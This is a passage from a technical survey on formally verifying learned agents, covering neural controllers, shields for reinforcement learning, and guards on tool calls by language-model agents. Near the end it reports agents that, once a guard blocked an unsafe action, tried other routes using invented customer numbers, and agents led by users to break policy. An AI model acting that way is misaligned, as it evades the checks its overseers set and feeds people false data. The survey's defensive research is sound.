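| Four machines | 10,331,493 | 11,629 | 2 h 21 min | All jobs finished with probability 0.58 |
| Three trains | 217 | 11 | 7 s | All trains arrive with probability 0.99 |
| Three philosophers | 190 | 7 | 1 s | Failure (starvation or a clash over a fork) has probability 0 |

The machine benchmark also has about 2 billion transitions, and the model checker Storm ran out of memory after 22 minutes on the full MDP. But Storm was computing the best result that any policy could achieve, which is much harder than evaluating one policy. Storm did finish on the train benchmark, where the best possible value was also 0.99, so those agents were close to optimal.

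The number of agents also limits the method. In the philosophers benchmark, it handled 18 agents, but with 19 the model became too large to read in. In each state, the program goes through every combination of the agents' actions, although the networks pick only one. With two actions each, 18 agents have 262,144 combinations. Gross and colleagues expect a better implementation to handle more agents.

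Gross and colleagues also checked the teams under attack. The attacker uses the network's own weights to calculate a small amount of noise that will mislead it, and adds this noise to each agent's view. The risk that the machines run out of money rose from 0.004 to 0.1, and the philosophers became certain to fail. Gross and colleagues then gave each agent a "denoiser", a second network that tries to remove the noise. This restored the machines and the trains to their original results. But adding denoisers made the previously working philosophers fail with probability 1 even when nobody attacked them. The fault showed up before deployment because the model checker treated the denoisers as part of the system.

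These results cover only one method of attack, so a better attack within the same noise limit could do more damage. The check also replaces a policy that chooses actions at random with one that always takes the most probable action, so the proof does not apply if the real agent keeps choosing at random.

### When the states are continuous

Distance and speed are real numbers, and rounding them changes the system. One can avoid rounding by writing the network and the environment as one set of constraints and having a solver look for a violation of the property being checked. *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, by Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues, introduced this approach for agents controlled by ReLU networks.

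The constraints form a mixed-integer linear program, which consists of linear inequalities over real variables and whole-number variables. A ReLU node y = max(0, z), whose input z lies between known limits l < 0 and u > 0, becomes

- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·δ
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

where δ is 0 or 1. If δ = 1, these force y = z, and if δ = 0, they force y = 0. The environment's steps have to be linear too, or at least made of linear pieces.

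Take a one-node network at the crossing. It computes y = max(0, d − 4) from the person's distance d in metres, and the robot starts if y ≥ 0.5. At each step the person either stands still or comes 3 metres closer, and the robot needs two steps to get across. Is there a starting distance d₀ between 0 and 20 for which the robot starts and the person reaches the crossing too early? If the person approaches twice, the distance after two steps is d₀ − 6, so the solver needs

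d₀ − 4 ≥ 0.5 and d₀ − 6 ≤ 0.

It may return d₀ = 5, a distance at which the robot starts and the person reaches the crossing before the robot has left it. If retraining changes the network to max(0, d − 6), the robot starts only at distances of 6.5 metres or more, and the constraints have no solution on any of the person's four possible paths. That proves the claim for every distance in the range, including the infinitely many that a grid of test points would miss.

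Verification takes more computation with each step, because the network runs again and the solver needs another copy of it. For ten steps with a 300-node network, the solver must determine 3,000 values of δ. If the environment has two options at each step, there are also 1,024 paths. A verifier can put all the paths into one large program, or check them in parallel and stop at the first violation. The parallel method is good at finding errors that occur within a few steps.

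The dynamics of a turning aircraft are not piecewise linear. As a workaround, *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) mentions representing the dynamics with a second network and verifying the two networks together. The second network is then part of the environment model, and its errors matter as much as any others.

### Bounded and unbounded time

The constraint method is sound and complete when the number of steps is fixed, so it always gives the right answer given enough time. But if the environment is nondeterministic, the problem is PSPACE-hard even for a fixed number of steps, and the time needed may grow exponentially or worse.

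Without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can give the right answer for every system. The proof again uses a Turing machine, whose whole tape can be stored in the decimal digits of a single real number. The environment moves along the tape by multiplying or dividing by ten, and whether the system ever reaches a certain state depends on whether the machine halts. The proof works even if the environment is deterministic and the network always outputs the same number, so the difficulty comes more from state variables with unlimited precision than from the network.

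Verifiers can still prove particular systems safe forever. They often do this by finding a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe one, then showing that no step leads out of it. This requires checking only a single step from the states in the set, which is a much smaller problem. Finding the set is the hard part, and failing to find one doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

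In *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (2023), Hosseini and Lomuscio gave what they describe as the first sound algorithm for verifying, over unbounded time, an agent controlled by a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) extended bounded and unbounded checks to groups of such agents and to all of linear temporal logic, which can express "always" and "eventually". A verifier can now check whether a robot with a learned memory eventually crosses, as well as whether it avoids collisions.

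### How large a network

Tools for checking input-output properties can now handle networks with far more than 300 nodes. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared them since 2020. Its benchmarks have ranged from the ACAS Xu networks to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. For a network of that size, though, the property checked is typically that tiny changes to one particular picture do not change the network's answer. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies Reluplex to convolutional networks, the type most often used for images.

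Closed-loop results involve much smaller networks. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 hidden nodes each, and those of Gross and colleagues have two layers of at most 128 nodes. But the horizons can be long. One collision that Bak and Tran found takes 159 seconds to develop, with a new decision every second, and their proofs have no fixed limit on the number of steps.

Any method that only *runs* the network is hardly affected by the network's size. Bak and Tran point out that their method works for a network of any size and design, and Gross and colleagues' method has the same advantage. However, these methods need a small number of possible inputs. Five numbers on a grid are manageable, but a camera image of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms.

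### Learned perception

Cameras also cause a more basic problem. To prove "if a person is near, the network reports NEAR", the verifier has to define which images show a person who is near. Nobody has a formula for that, and one would have to cover every coat, umbrella, shadow and dirty lens.

Part of the problem disappears if the rest of the agent is an ordinary program. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues) studies agents that use networks for perception and conventional logic for choosing actions. It uses the same kind of constraints to check what a coalition of agents can achieve within a fixed number of steps. But the model must still describe the perception network's inputs, which are images if the agent uses a camera.

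Researchers have tried several ways round this on TaxiNet, an experimental network from Boeing that helps steer an aircraft along a runway or taxiway. It estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error from a camera image. A controller uses these estimates to steer. The closed-loop claim to check is that the aircraft stays on the tarmac.

In 2023, Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network in the model with a table of error probabilities. They ran the network on a representative set of labelled images and counted how often it gave each estimate for each true position. An ordinary checker can handle the resulting probabilistic model, however large the network is.

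Suppose the crossing robot's network reports AWAY for 20 of 1,000 test images in which the person is NEAR, an error rate of 2%, and the robot starts only after two AWAY reports in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance of two wrong reports about someone standing at the kerb is 0.02², or 0.04%. But if the network misses people in dark coats, it will miss the same person again in the next frame, and the chance may be close to 2%, fifty times as high. A table of single-image error rates would be the same in both cases. The rates also depend on when and where the test images were taken, as with the recordings of the street.

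Sydney Katz and colleagues (2021) trained a second network to produce images of the runway from the aircraft's position and heading, plus a few numbers for other variation in the image. They connected this generator to the network that steers the aircraft. The combined network takes only a few numbers as input, so existing closed-loop tools can analyse it. Katz and colleagues proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre for all the images the generator can produce.

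Unlike the error-rate method, this approach keeps the real controller in the proof, but it uses the generator as the environment model. If the generator never produces an image of a wet runway reflecting the sun, the proof does not cover that case. Katz and colleagues therefore also measured how well the generator covers real images. They tested this on samples, so the result does not guarantee that the generator covers every real image.

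**Contracts.** The third way is to work out how accurate the perception network must be, prove that the closed loop is safe with any network that accurate, and check the actual network's accuracy separately. Păsăreanu and colleagues also developed a method that automatically computes the weakest condition on the network that guarantees safety, and applied it to the taxiing aircraft.

An engineer at the crossing might propose this contract: the network may wrongly report AWAY once, but never twice in a row. It seems enough for a robot that waits for two AWAY reports, since at least one of them must be right. A model checker finds the flaw:

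| Step | Person | Report | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AWAY | AWAY (correct) | Waits |
| 2 | NEAR | AWAY (wrong) | Starts |
| 3 | IN | – | On the crossing |

The first report was right, but it was out of date by the time the robot used it. The proof requires that a second AWAY report in a row always be correct. The extra report therefore protects the person only if the network is right when the robot decides, and it does not reduce a 2% error rate at that moment.

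With a contract, the engineers know which mistakes to look for, and they can keep the proof when they replace the network, but they must show that the new one meets the same condition. For a camera, the evidence is again a collection of labelled images, here of people who have just reached the kerb, and it has the same statistical limits as the recordings of the street.

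## Keeping a guarantee after the system has learned

Suppose the crossing robot passes its check and is deployed. Over a few months it learns to start when the person is NEAR, or to drive more gently, which makes crossing take two steps. As shown earlier, either change makes the forbidden state (CROSS, IN) reachable. The original proof is still correct, but only for the way the robot behaved when it was checked.

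The designer could permit only changes that can't break the proof. Or the robot could learn without restriction, as long as a checker approves each change before the robot uses it. The designer could also leave the learner unchanged and add a component that blocks unsafe commands before they reach the wheels.

### Edits that preserve a proof

Gordon studied the first two options for agents whose plans are small automata. In her example, the far rover collects or delivers samples, the middle rover receives or delivers them, and the lander transmits, pauses or receives. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint actions. At each step, every agent picks an action that its current state allows, observes what the others did, and moves to the next state in its plan.

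The agents learn by evolution, which means making small random edits to a plan and keeping those that work well. Gordon asks which kinds of edit can break a property that held before:

| Edit to a single plan | "Never" properties | "Eventually answers" properties |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a step | Safe | Safe |
| Allow fewer actions on a step | Safe | Safe |
| Add a step | May break | May break |
| Allow more actions on an existing step | May break | May break |
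| Move an action from one existing step to another from the same state | Safe | May break |
| Stay: make an action lead back to the current state | Safe | May break |
| Move an action to a new step that leads to another state | May break | May break |

Deletions are safe for response properties, even when the deleted step lies between a request and its answer, because every run that used the step disappears too. The remaining runs were all possible before the edit, and all of them satisfied the property. The same argument works for any property that has to hold on every run. It doesn't work for claims that something is possible, such as "R1 can get itself across", because the deleted step may have been the only way to do it.

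Deletion can also preserve a property vacuously, by leaving the plan with no runs. Suppose the crossing robot must start whenever the person is AWAY, and its designer has proved that a waiting robot eventually crosses. The motor then develops a fault, so the robot deletes "start" from its plan. The plan now permits no step from the starting state, (WAIT, AWAY), so there is no run that could violate the property. Gordon says that the learner must check that the plan still permits some run, but she leaves an efficient way to check this to later work.

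The natural repair is to let the robot stay in WAIT, which is the "stay" edit in the table. Gordon suggests this edit for a middle rover that gets stuck at the lander and has to remain in DELIVERING for a while. In a single plan, the edit makes no new state or action reachable, so "never" properties still hold. But it adds a loop that may keep the crossing robot waiting forever, so the guarantee that it eventually crosses no longer holds.

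### One agent's edit in a joint plan

Some of these results change when each agent has its own plan. Suppose the lander learns to stay in TRANSMITTING in a situation where it used to move to RECEIVING. Gordon shows that this edit, though it looks harmless in the lander's own plan, makes a new state reachable in the joint plan, in which both rovers are in DELIVERING and the lander is in TRANSMITTING. The middle rover can only deliver in that state, and the lander may transmit at the same time, a combination that the rovers' invariance property forbids.

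For a team with separate plans, only deletions and restrictions remain safe without a new check. Each agent can make these edits without telling the others. But an agent that can only give up behaviour can't learn much. The crossing robot could become more cautious, but it could never learn to use a safe side crossing that its plan didn't already include.

### Checking only what changed

After any other edit, the agents have to check again, and Gordon's main aim was to make this recheck fast. Most of the earlier search is still valid. If the crossing robot learns to start when the person is NEAR, the new search can begin at (WAIT, NEAR) and try only the new action. That action leads to (CROSS, AWAY), (CROSS, NEAR) and (CROSS, IN), so the checker finds the violation in one step.

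If an edit leads only to states that the checker has already searched, an invariance check can stop there, because nothing beyond those states has changed. A check of a response property has to continue, because the new path may bring an unanswered request into an old loop that was harmless when no request was pending.

Gordon also gives two tests that need no search. They apply when an agent learns to allow another action on a step that its single or shared plan already contains. This makes no new state reachable, so an invariance property requires checking only that the new action is not forbidden.

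The test for response properties is cruder. It rejects an edit if the new action counts as a request, or if every action previously allowed on that step was an answer and the new one isn't. Suppose the far rover delivers and the lander answers by receiving on a certain step. If an edit lets the lander pause on that step instead, the delivery might go unanswered, so the test rejects the edit. It does so even if the lander would always receive one step later, because it doesn't check later steps. The test can therefore reject edits that preserve the property, but it never accepts one that breaks it.

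### Gordon's timing experiment

Gordon timed these methods on randomly generated automata rather than on the rover plans. Each of three agents had 25 or 45 states, and there were again 12 joint actions. With 45 states per agent, the joint plan has 91,125 states. She ran each method 30 times, six times for each of five properties. These are the average times with 45 states per agent, after an edit that allowed one more action on an existing step:

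| Property | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Full check | 2,871 s |
| Response | Search from the changed states | 2,424 s |
| Response | Test without a search | 0.000006 s |
| Invariance | Full check | 0.2 s |
| Invariance | Test without a search | 0.000002 s |

Gordon describes the result for response properties as a half-billion-fold speedup, but 50% of the fast test's predictions were false alarms, compared with 33% for agents with 25 states. She replies that an agent could use the test to try a long series of edits in less time than one full check takes. That defence is reasonable if the agent has many edits to choose from, but the test may still reject the one the agent needs.

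The speedup also depends on how much work the full check had to do. It listed every violation instead of stopping at the first, and it found an average of 12,553 per run, each of which involved a further search. In another experiment, Gordon redirected one randomly chosen step of a plan. None of these changes caused a violation, and the full check of response properties took only 0.77 seconds. The fast test is still about 130,000 times faster than that. Searching from the changed states took 0.09 seconds, about eight times faster than the full check, whereas its speedup in the table is not statistically significant.

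Gordon's plans do not specify why an agent chooses one permitted action over another. She says the choice might depend on sensor readings, but leaves this out because it is irrelevant to properties about sequences of actions. The proof therefore covers every way of choosing, but the model contains nothing about the planet. The proof that the middle rover never delivers during a transmission doesn't depend on the terrain, and nobody could use the same model to prove that the rover never drives into a crater. The only assumptions about the environment are that the agents act in step and correctly observe each other's actions.

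### Checking again with new measurements

A self-adaptive program may need checking again when its surroundings change, even if its own plan stays the same. Radu Calinescu, Carlo Ghezzi, Marta Kwiatkowska and Raffaela Mirandola argued in 2012 that such programs should run a probabilistic model checker while they operate, a method known as runtime quantitative verification. The program measures its environment, updates the probabilities in its model, computes which of its configurations still meet the requirements, and switches to the best one. The 2026 plan manager that checks its rules before every episode works this way.

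In the earlier example, the robot could start with any probability p up to 0.5 when a person who was AWAY jumped to IN with probability q = 0.001. If its estimate of q rises to 0.002, it has to reduce p to 0.25 or less to keep the risk, p × q, within the limit of 0.0005. A designer can work out the formula in advance, so the robot only has to insert the new estimate.

Estimates lag behind changes in the environment. Suppose the robot estimates q from the last 1,000 steps that began with the person AWAY. When the local school lets out, q rises from 0.001 to 0.004. After another 250 such steps, which take more than eight minutes, the estimate will have risen to only 0.00175 on average. The robot therefore sets p to 0.29, and the real risk is 0.0011, more than twice the limit. The robot's calculation is correct for its model, but the model's value of q still includes steps from before the change.

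Using only the last 100 steps would discard old data sooner, but those steps would often contain no jumps, making the estimate zero. The intervals described earlier prevent this mistake, but they also make the robot more cautious.

### Shields

A shield lets the agent learn freely but controls which actions it can take. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield before training starts from a safety property and a coarse model of the environment. They treat the problem as a game in which, at each turn, the environment chooses what the agent observes and then the agent chooses an action. An algorithm finds all the states from which the agent can avoid violating the property forever, whatever the environment does within the model. The shield permits an action only if it leads to one of these states.

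The paper's example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The shield computed from the resulting 602-state game prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the tank could gain 6 litres before the valve is allowed to close again.

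For the one-step crossing robot, the shield is the original rule that the robot may start only when the person is AWAY. The robot that needs two steps may start when the person is AWAY and be halfway over when the person is NEAR. Nothing bad has happened yet, but the algorithm rules out this state because the person may step onto the crossing next. The shield therefore never lets this robot start. To get a useful shield, the designer has to add a more distant position, FAR, from which the person needs three steps to reach the crossing.

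The designer can install the shield before the learner, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the learner, where it replaces unsafe choices. In the second arrangement, the shield has to stay in place after training, because the learner may attribute the reward for the safe replacement to its own unsafe choice. The crossing robot might learn to request "start" all the time and rely on the shield to hold it back. Removing the shield because the robot had never hit anybody would then make it dangerous.

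Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four simulated settings. The reported times for computing a shield were two seconds or less. A neural network learning to drive a car around a block was still crashing at the end of training without a shield, but never crashed with one. Shielded agents also learned faster in most of the experiments. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the shield made no difference to performance, but it stopped the submarine from breaking its safety rules about when to surface.

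The experiments do not test how well a shield works with an inaccurate model or unreliable sensors. The two grid worlds used a precise model of the environment. In *Seaquest*, the learner received only the screen image, but the shield read the depth, oxygen and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. On a street, a shield would have to get the person's position from a camera, and could make the same mistakes as the robot.

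### Shields for several agents

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to agents that learn together. A central shield monitors the agents' joint action and corrects it if necessary, changing the actions of as few agents as possible. If both robots at the narrow crossing decide to go, the shield needs to hold back only one of them. The model can again be coarse. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest, for example, that a low-resolution satellite image might be enough to build a shield for a team of rescue robots, which would then learn the details of the terrain themselves.

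The cost of computing a central shield grows exponentially with the number of agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues therefore also divide the state space among several smaller shields, and agents move from one shield to another as they travel. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) write in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* that this saves much computation only if very few agents ever interact.

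Brorholt and colleagues give every agent its own shield, and the shields do not communicate. Their example is a line of ten cars in which an outside driver controls the front car and learning agents control the other nine. Every second, each agent chooses to speed up, slow down or hold its speed, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 joint actions. The gap between each car and the one in front must stay between 0 and 200 metres. Each shield uses only that gap and the speeds of the two cars.

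On its own, a shield can't guarantee the gap in front of its car unless that car is the last one. Any other car can be hit from behind, and in this model a crash brings both cars to a standstill that neither can control. The car that was hit can then no longer guarantee the gap in front of it. Brorholt and colleagues solve this with assume-guarantee reasoning. For each shield, they assume that the car behind will not cause a crash, because that car's own shield guarantees it. The argument begins with the last car, which has nobody behind it.

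This reduced the time to compute the shields from hours to seconds in the two case studies, although the designer has to supply the promises. As with the promises at the narrow crossing, a car can change its driving style without affecting the other cars' proofs. But if a person takes over a car in the middle of the line and switches off its shield, the proof for the car in front can no longer rely on one of its assumptions.

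### Constraints from a coarse map

A shield that must prevent every possible violation may leave the agents with nothing useful to do. Riley (2022), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints*, allows requirements that limit a risk instead of excluding it. An engineer first builds an abstract MDP of the whole team, keeping only the features that matter for the mission and its safety. A state might record which room each robot is in, but not its exact position. A probabilistic model checker then identifies abstract policies that meet the requirements. The engineer chooses one, which constrains what the agents may do while they learn the details.

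In one of Riley's case studies, robots have to visit every patrol point three times while avoiding radiation as much as possible. In another, three agents collect flags from nine rooms watched by surveillance cameras, and the chosen policy puts some areas off limits. Riley writes that the learned policies are guaranteed to meet strict safety and functional requirements. That guarantee must be relative to the abstract MDP, because the model checker analyses only the MDP. Suppose a route passes through radiation three times, and in the model each pass has a 1% chance of disabling the robot. The total risk is just under 3%. If the true chance is 2% per pass, the total risk is 5.9%, so a policy that met a 3% limit in the model exceeds it in the building.

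Riley's two extensions deal with models that turn out to be wrong. In one, illustrated with a search-and-rescue example, the engineer updates the map with new information about the connections between rooms. The checker then produces a new abstract policy, and the agents keep what they learned wherever the old and new policies agree. This saves learning time, but it can't protect the agents before the error is found. The other extension lets the agents adjust their constraints at run time, using the same cycle of measuring and replanning as other self-adaptive software.

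### What survives an error in the model

Whether a guarantee still holds depends on what is wrong with the environment model. Brorholt and colleagues build their shields from an MDP by keeping its possible steps and discarding the probabilities. If people at the kerb become ten times as likely to step onto the crossing, the shield remains correct because it already allows for that step. But if people start jumping from AWAY to IN, which the model treats as impossible, the shield will allow a start that ends in a collision.

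| Guarantee | The agent learns something new | A probability is wrong | A real step is missing from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon's safe edits, for claims about the agents' own actions | Survives if the agent uses only safe edits | Survives | Survives if the agents still observe each other correctly |
| Runtime quantitative verification, for a limit on risk | Needs a new check | May fail until the estimate catches up | Lost |
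| A shield, for an "always" property | Survives while the shield is in place | Survives | Lost |
| Riley's constraints, for a limit on risk | Survives within the constraints | May fail | Lost |

A single unexpected step can have lasting effects on some shields. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues set up, the agent wins if the environment does something the model forbids, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. In their water-tank example, all such cases lead to a "paradise state" from which the agent always wins, so no action needs to be blocked there. Taken literally, this means one cyclist who jumps from AWAY to IN while the robot is waiting would disable the shield, and the robot could then start with somebody standing at the kerb.

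Engineers can avoid this. Alshiekh and colleagues show that the shield needs no memory of earlier steps if the latest observation determines the model's state. Such a shield would go back to blocking unsafe starts as soon as the cyclist had passed. If the latest observation is not enough, reaching the paradise state should set off an alarm and a fallback, as with the assumption monitors described earlier.

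Nathan Fulton and André Platzer studied what a learner should do after such an alarm. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), the agent uses only verified actions as long as its observations fit the model, which a ModelPlex monitor checks. When the observations stop fitting, the agent gives up its usual goal and tries to learn how to return to situations that the model describes. This is a sensible objective, but the safety proof covers only the period before the deviation.

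*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) starts with several candidate models of the environment. The agent takes only actions that are safe in every model its observations have not yet ruled out. The guarantee therefore holds even if some of the models are wrong, as long as one of them is correct.

Suppose the crossing robot considers two models, both with the extra position FAR. In the first, people approach by at most one position per step, so a robot that crosses in one step may start when the person is AWAY. In the second, people may approach by two positions per step, so the robot may start only when the person is FAR. The robot has to follow this stricter rule until it can rule out the second model. Seeing one fast cyclist would rule out the first model, but seeing slow pedestrians can never rule out the second, because it also permits people to be slow. The robot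 will therefore follow the stricter rule forever. The method is more useful when the models make conflicting predictions, for example about whether an obstacle moves in a straight line or in a circle.

### Shields that change during use

If the model improves while the agent is working, the shield should improve too. Masaki Waga and colleagues proposed in 2022 to learn an automaton of an unknown environment during training and compute the shield from it. This removes the need for a model written in advance, but the shield can only block dangers that the learned automaton contains. At the crossing, the robot might have to hit somebody before its shield could stop it from starting at the wrong moment. That may be acceptable in a simulator, where many agents do their early training.

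*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) is about computing shields while the agent runs. This could let a shield use the latest model, but the designer must choose how far ahead it looks. Brorholt and colleagues point out that an earlier multi-agent method, which looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, doesn't guarantee safety at every later time. A shield that looked one step ahead would let the two-step robot start when the person is AWAY, and would detect the problem only when the robot was halfway across.

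More recent work also covers changes in the property. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) deals with safety requirements that contain parameters. For example, an operator might require a robot to stay at least d metres from people, with d set to 3 on a dry day and 5 on an icy one.

Changing d can lead to a violation even if the shield for each value is correct, because a shield guarantees safety only from states in which a safe course of action still exists. If the robot is 4 metres from somebody when the operator changes d from 3 to 5, it is already violating the new requirement. If it is 6 metres away but moving too fast to stop within a metre, it soon will. The operator should therefore warn the robot before the stricter rule takes effect, so that it has time to reach a state from which the new shield can guarantee safety.

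Changing the property by adding a second shield can cause a similar problem. Brorholt and colleagues note that two sets of permitted actions can be combined only if they share at least one action in every state. Suppose one shield keeps the crossing robot away from pedestrians and another keeps it away from cars. With a pedestrian ahead and a car approaching from the side, the first may forbid driving on while the second forbids stopping. The robot then has no permitted action, although each shield alone would leave it one that avoids that shield's hazard. The designer has to compute one shield for both hazards, which would keep the robot out of that position.

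## Agents built on language models

A language model that books flights or tidies a disk is also a trained network that chooses actions, but the methods for verifying small networks don't work on it because it has billions of weights and its input can be any text. Its output is also text, and a surrounding program finds and carries out the requests for action in it, such as a call to a tool named `delete` with a file name as its argument. Verifiers therefore usually model the surrounding software and leave the language model unanalysed.

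*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent in three parts. The language model is a function from text to text, with no further assumptions. The tool runner takes a call and the current state of the tools, such as a customer database, and returns an output and a new state. The runtime passes the language model's calls to the tool runner and the outputs back to the model as further input.

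The tool interface is easy to model because it already lists the tools, their arguments and the results they may return. The permissions, which determine which calls go through, are also easy to model. The verifier can also model a workflow that the developer fixed in advance, or a plan that the language model writes out before acting. For agents that talk to each other, the verifier can include the message protocol, which determines who may send what and when. The verifier usually models the language model itself as an unrestricted source of actions, which may request any call at any step. This over-approximation covers what the language model does when it works correctly, when it makes mistakes, and after it reads hostile instructions on a web page.

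### A backup before any deletion

Suppose an agent tidies a shared drive, and the owner's rule is that it must not delete a file before a backup has succeeded. In temporal logic, the rule is

¬delete W backup_ok

where W means "weak until": no deletion happens until a backup succeeds, and if none ever succeeds, no deletion ever happens. A three-state automaton can check this by reading the calls and their results one at a time, starting in UNSAVED:

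| State | Backup succeeds | Backup fails | Delete | Any other call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSAVED | SAVED | UNSAVED | VIOLATION | UNSAVED |
| SAVED | SAVED | SAVED | SAVED | SAVED |
| VIOLATION | VIOLATION | VIOLATION | VIOLATION | VIOLATION |

The language model proposes this plan:

1. List the files.
2. Back up the drive.
3. Delete the old files.

The checker runs the plan and the automaton together and finds a violation, even though the steps appear to be in the right order. The model of the tools allows a backup to fail, for instance because the disk is full. If the backup fails, the automaton is still in UNSAVED at step 3, so the deletion leads to VIOLATION. The counterexample is "list, backup fails, delete", and the repair is to stop if step 2 fails. If the model of the backup tool had included only success, the original plan would have passed.

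Many agents don't write a plan, so the verifier has to use the unrestricted source of actions instead. The checker then returns a counterexample with a single call, `delete`. Better instructions to the language model can't remove this counterexample, because the model of the agent still permits every call. A simple shield removes it by placing a gate between the language model and the tools that tracks the automaton's state and blocks `delete` in UNSAVED. With the gate in the product, VIOLATION is unreachable, and the proof still holds if the developer replaces the language model.

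The verifier can't prove that the agent ever does its job, just as it can't prove that the crossing robot ever starts when the robot is allowed to start but doesn't have to. Whether the agent does its job has to be tested instead.

### Checking a workflow before it runs

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for language-model agents. They classify each study by its stage (writing the rule, checking it, or acting on a violation), by when the check happens, and by its formal basis. Fifteen studies check before the agent acts, eight while it acts and six afterwards, and the other nine don't tie the check to a particular time. Temporal logic is the most common basis, used in 13 studies, and only one study uses a probabilistic model. These counts are approximate. One reviewer selected the studies,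 and when three of the team later repeated the search, they found 11 relevant papers that the review had missed.

In some development frameworks, developers build an agent as a graph, which can be checked before the agent runs. In LangGraph, for example, the graph's nodes are language-model calls, tools, branching points and human approvals. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts such graphs automatically from four frameworks, so nobody has to write a model by hand. The program looks for structural defects such as dead ends, then combines the graph with an automaton for each temporal rule, as in the backup example. It treats every branch as possible, regardless of which one the language model would take, so false alarms are likely. Xavier and colleagues have not measured how many there are.

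They tried the program on 18 workflows they had written themselves, with typical mistakes included on purpose. Five had a structural defect and ten had no human approval step, which shows that the program finds such faults but not how common they are in practice. The comparison with testing is more informative, because the graph check found a path on which an email draft skipped human review, and ten random runs of each workflow had missed it. The workflows were small, and the largest product had 24 states. The structural checks alone took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes.

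This works when the developer has fixed the graph. An agent that chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one has no graph to extract, or only a trivial one in which a language-model node can lead to any tool.

### Checking each call

Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues built, checks calls as the language model generates them. Its rule language has a "before" pattern that can refer to the result of an earlier call. The backup rule might look like this:

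`before(delete(path=p), True, b:backup(path=q), output(b) == "success" && p == q)`

Agent-C enforces rules such as requiring an agent to call `backup` for path p and receive "success" before it deletes anything at that path. When the language model produces a call, Agent-C appends it to the record of the session and uses a solver to check whether any continuation of that record could satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With an open-weight model, it can resample from the start of the call. Commercial providers don't expose the necessary probabilities, so with their models it has to send the whole prompt again.

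Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record complied with the rules before a call, it still complies after any call that Agent-C allows. For a rule such as "after opening a file, close it", compliance means only that closing the file later is still logically possible. A session can therefore finish with the file open, in which case Agent-C ends it with an error status.

On τ-bench, a set of 165 customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline in which a language model plays the customer, Agent-C raised conformance with the policies from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The 100% follows from the theorem, as long as the formal rules match the written policies. The share of tasks completed also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5, which the theorem doesn't predict. In extra tasks where the customer tried to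 make the agent break a rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action more than 20% of the time in the shop setting without a guard, and never with Agent-C.

*VeriGuard* (2025) describes a system in which a language model turns a plain-language request into a policy function and a set of formal conditions. A verifier proves that the function meets the conditions, and the function then checks every action before the agent carries it out. The proof covers only the function's code, so it gives no protection if the conditions themselves are wrong.

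An agent may not be useful once its bad calls are blocked. Dantas and colleagues give much weight to a 2026 study by Tanmay Sah and others, also on τ-bench, in which a guard stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, though, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the guard blocked one route, the agents tried others, often with invented customer numbers. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax" and rate the certainty of the evidence as very low because it comes from one study of two open-weight models.

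The results for Agent-C suggest that a guard does not inevitably lower the rate of safe and correct completion. The Agent-C paper, by Kamath and colleagues, defines "utility" as success while complying with the policy, which is nearly the same measure, although Dantas and colleagues write that safe and correct completion was not reported. With the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, utility on the shop tasks was 53.31% with Agent-C and 25.52% without any guard. The two studies used different language models and different guards, so it is not yet clear which explains the difference in their results. A plausible reason is that Agent-C makes the language model look for a permitted call at the same point, whereas a plain refusal leaves the model to choose its next step.

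### When agents share tools

Only two of the 38 studies verify systems of several agents. One checks how a language model assigns tasks to manufacturing robots. The other, AgentVerify, treats the language model as an unrestricted source of actions inside a finite-state machine. According to Dantas and colleagues, both represent the whole system as a single automaton, and neither examines what one agent can guarantee regardless of what the others do.

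Checking agents individually can miss failures that arise from their interaction, as the backup rule shows. Agent A backs up a report and receives "success". Agent B, whose job is to free disk space, removes the backup. Agent A then deletes the report. The report is lost even though A followed its rule and B had no rule to break. Kamath and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that no other process changes the state of the tools. To drop that assumption, the verifier has to model both agents and add an event that returns the automaton from SAVED to UNSAVED when any process removes the backup.

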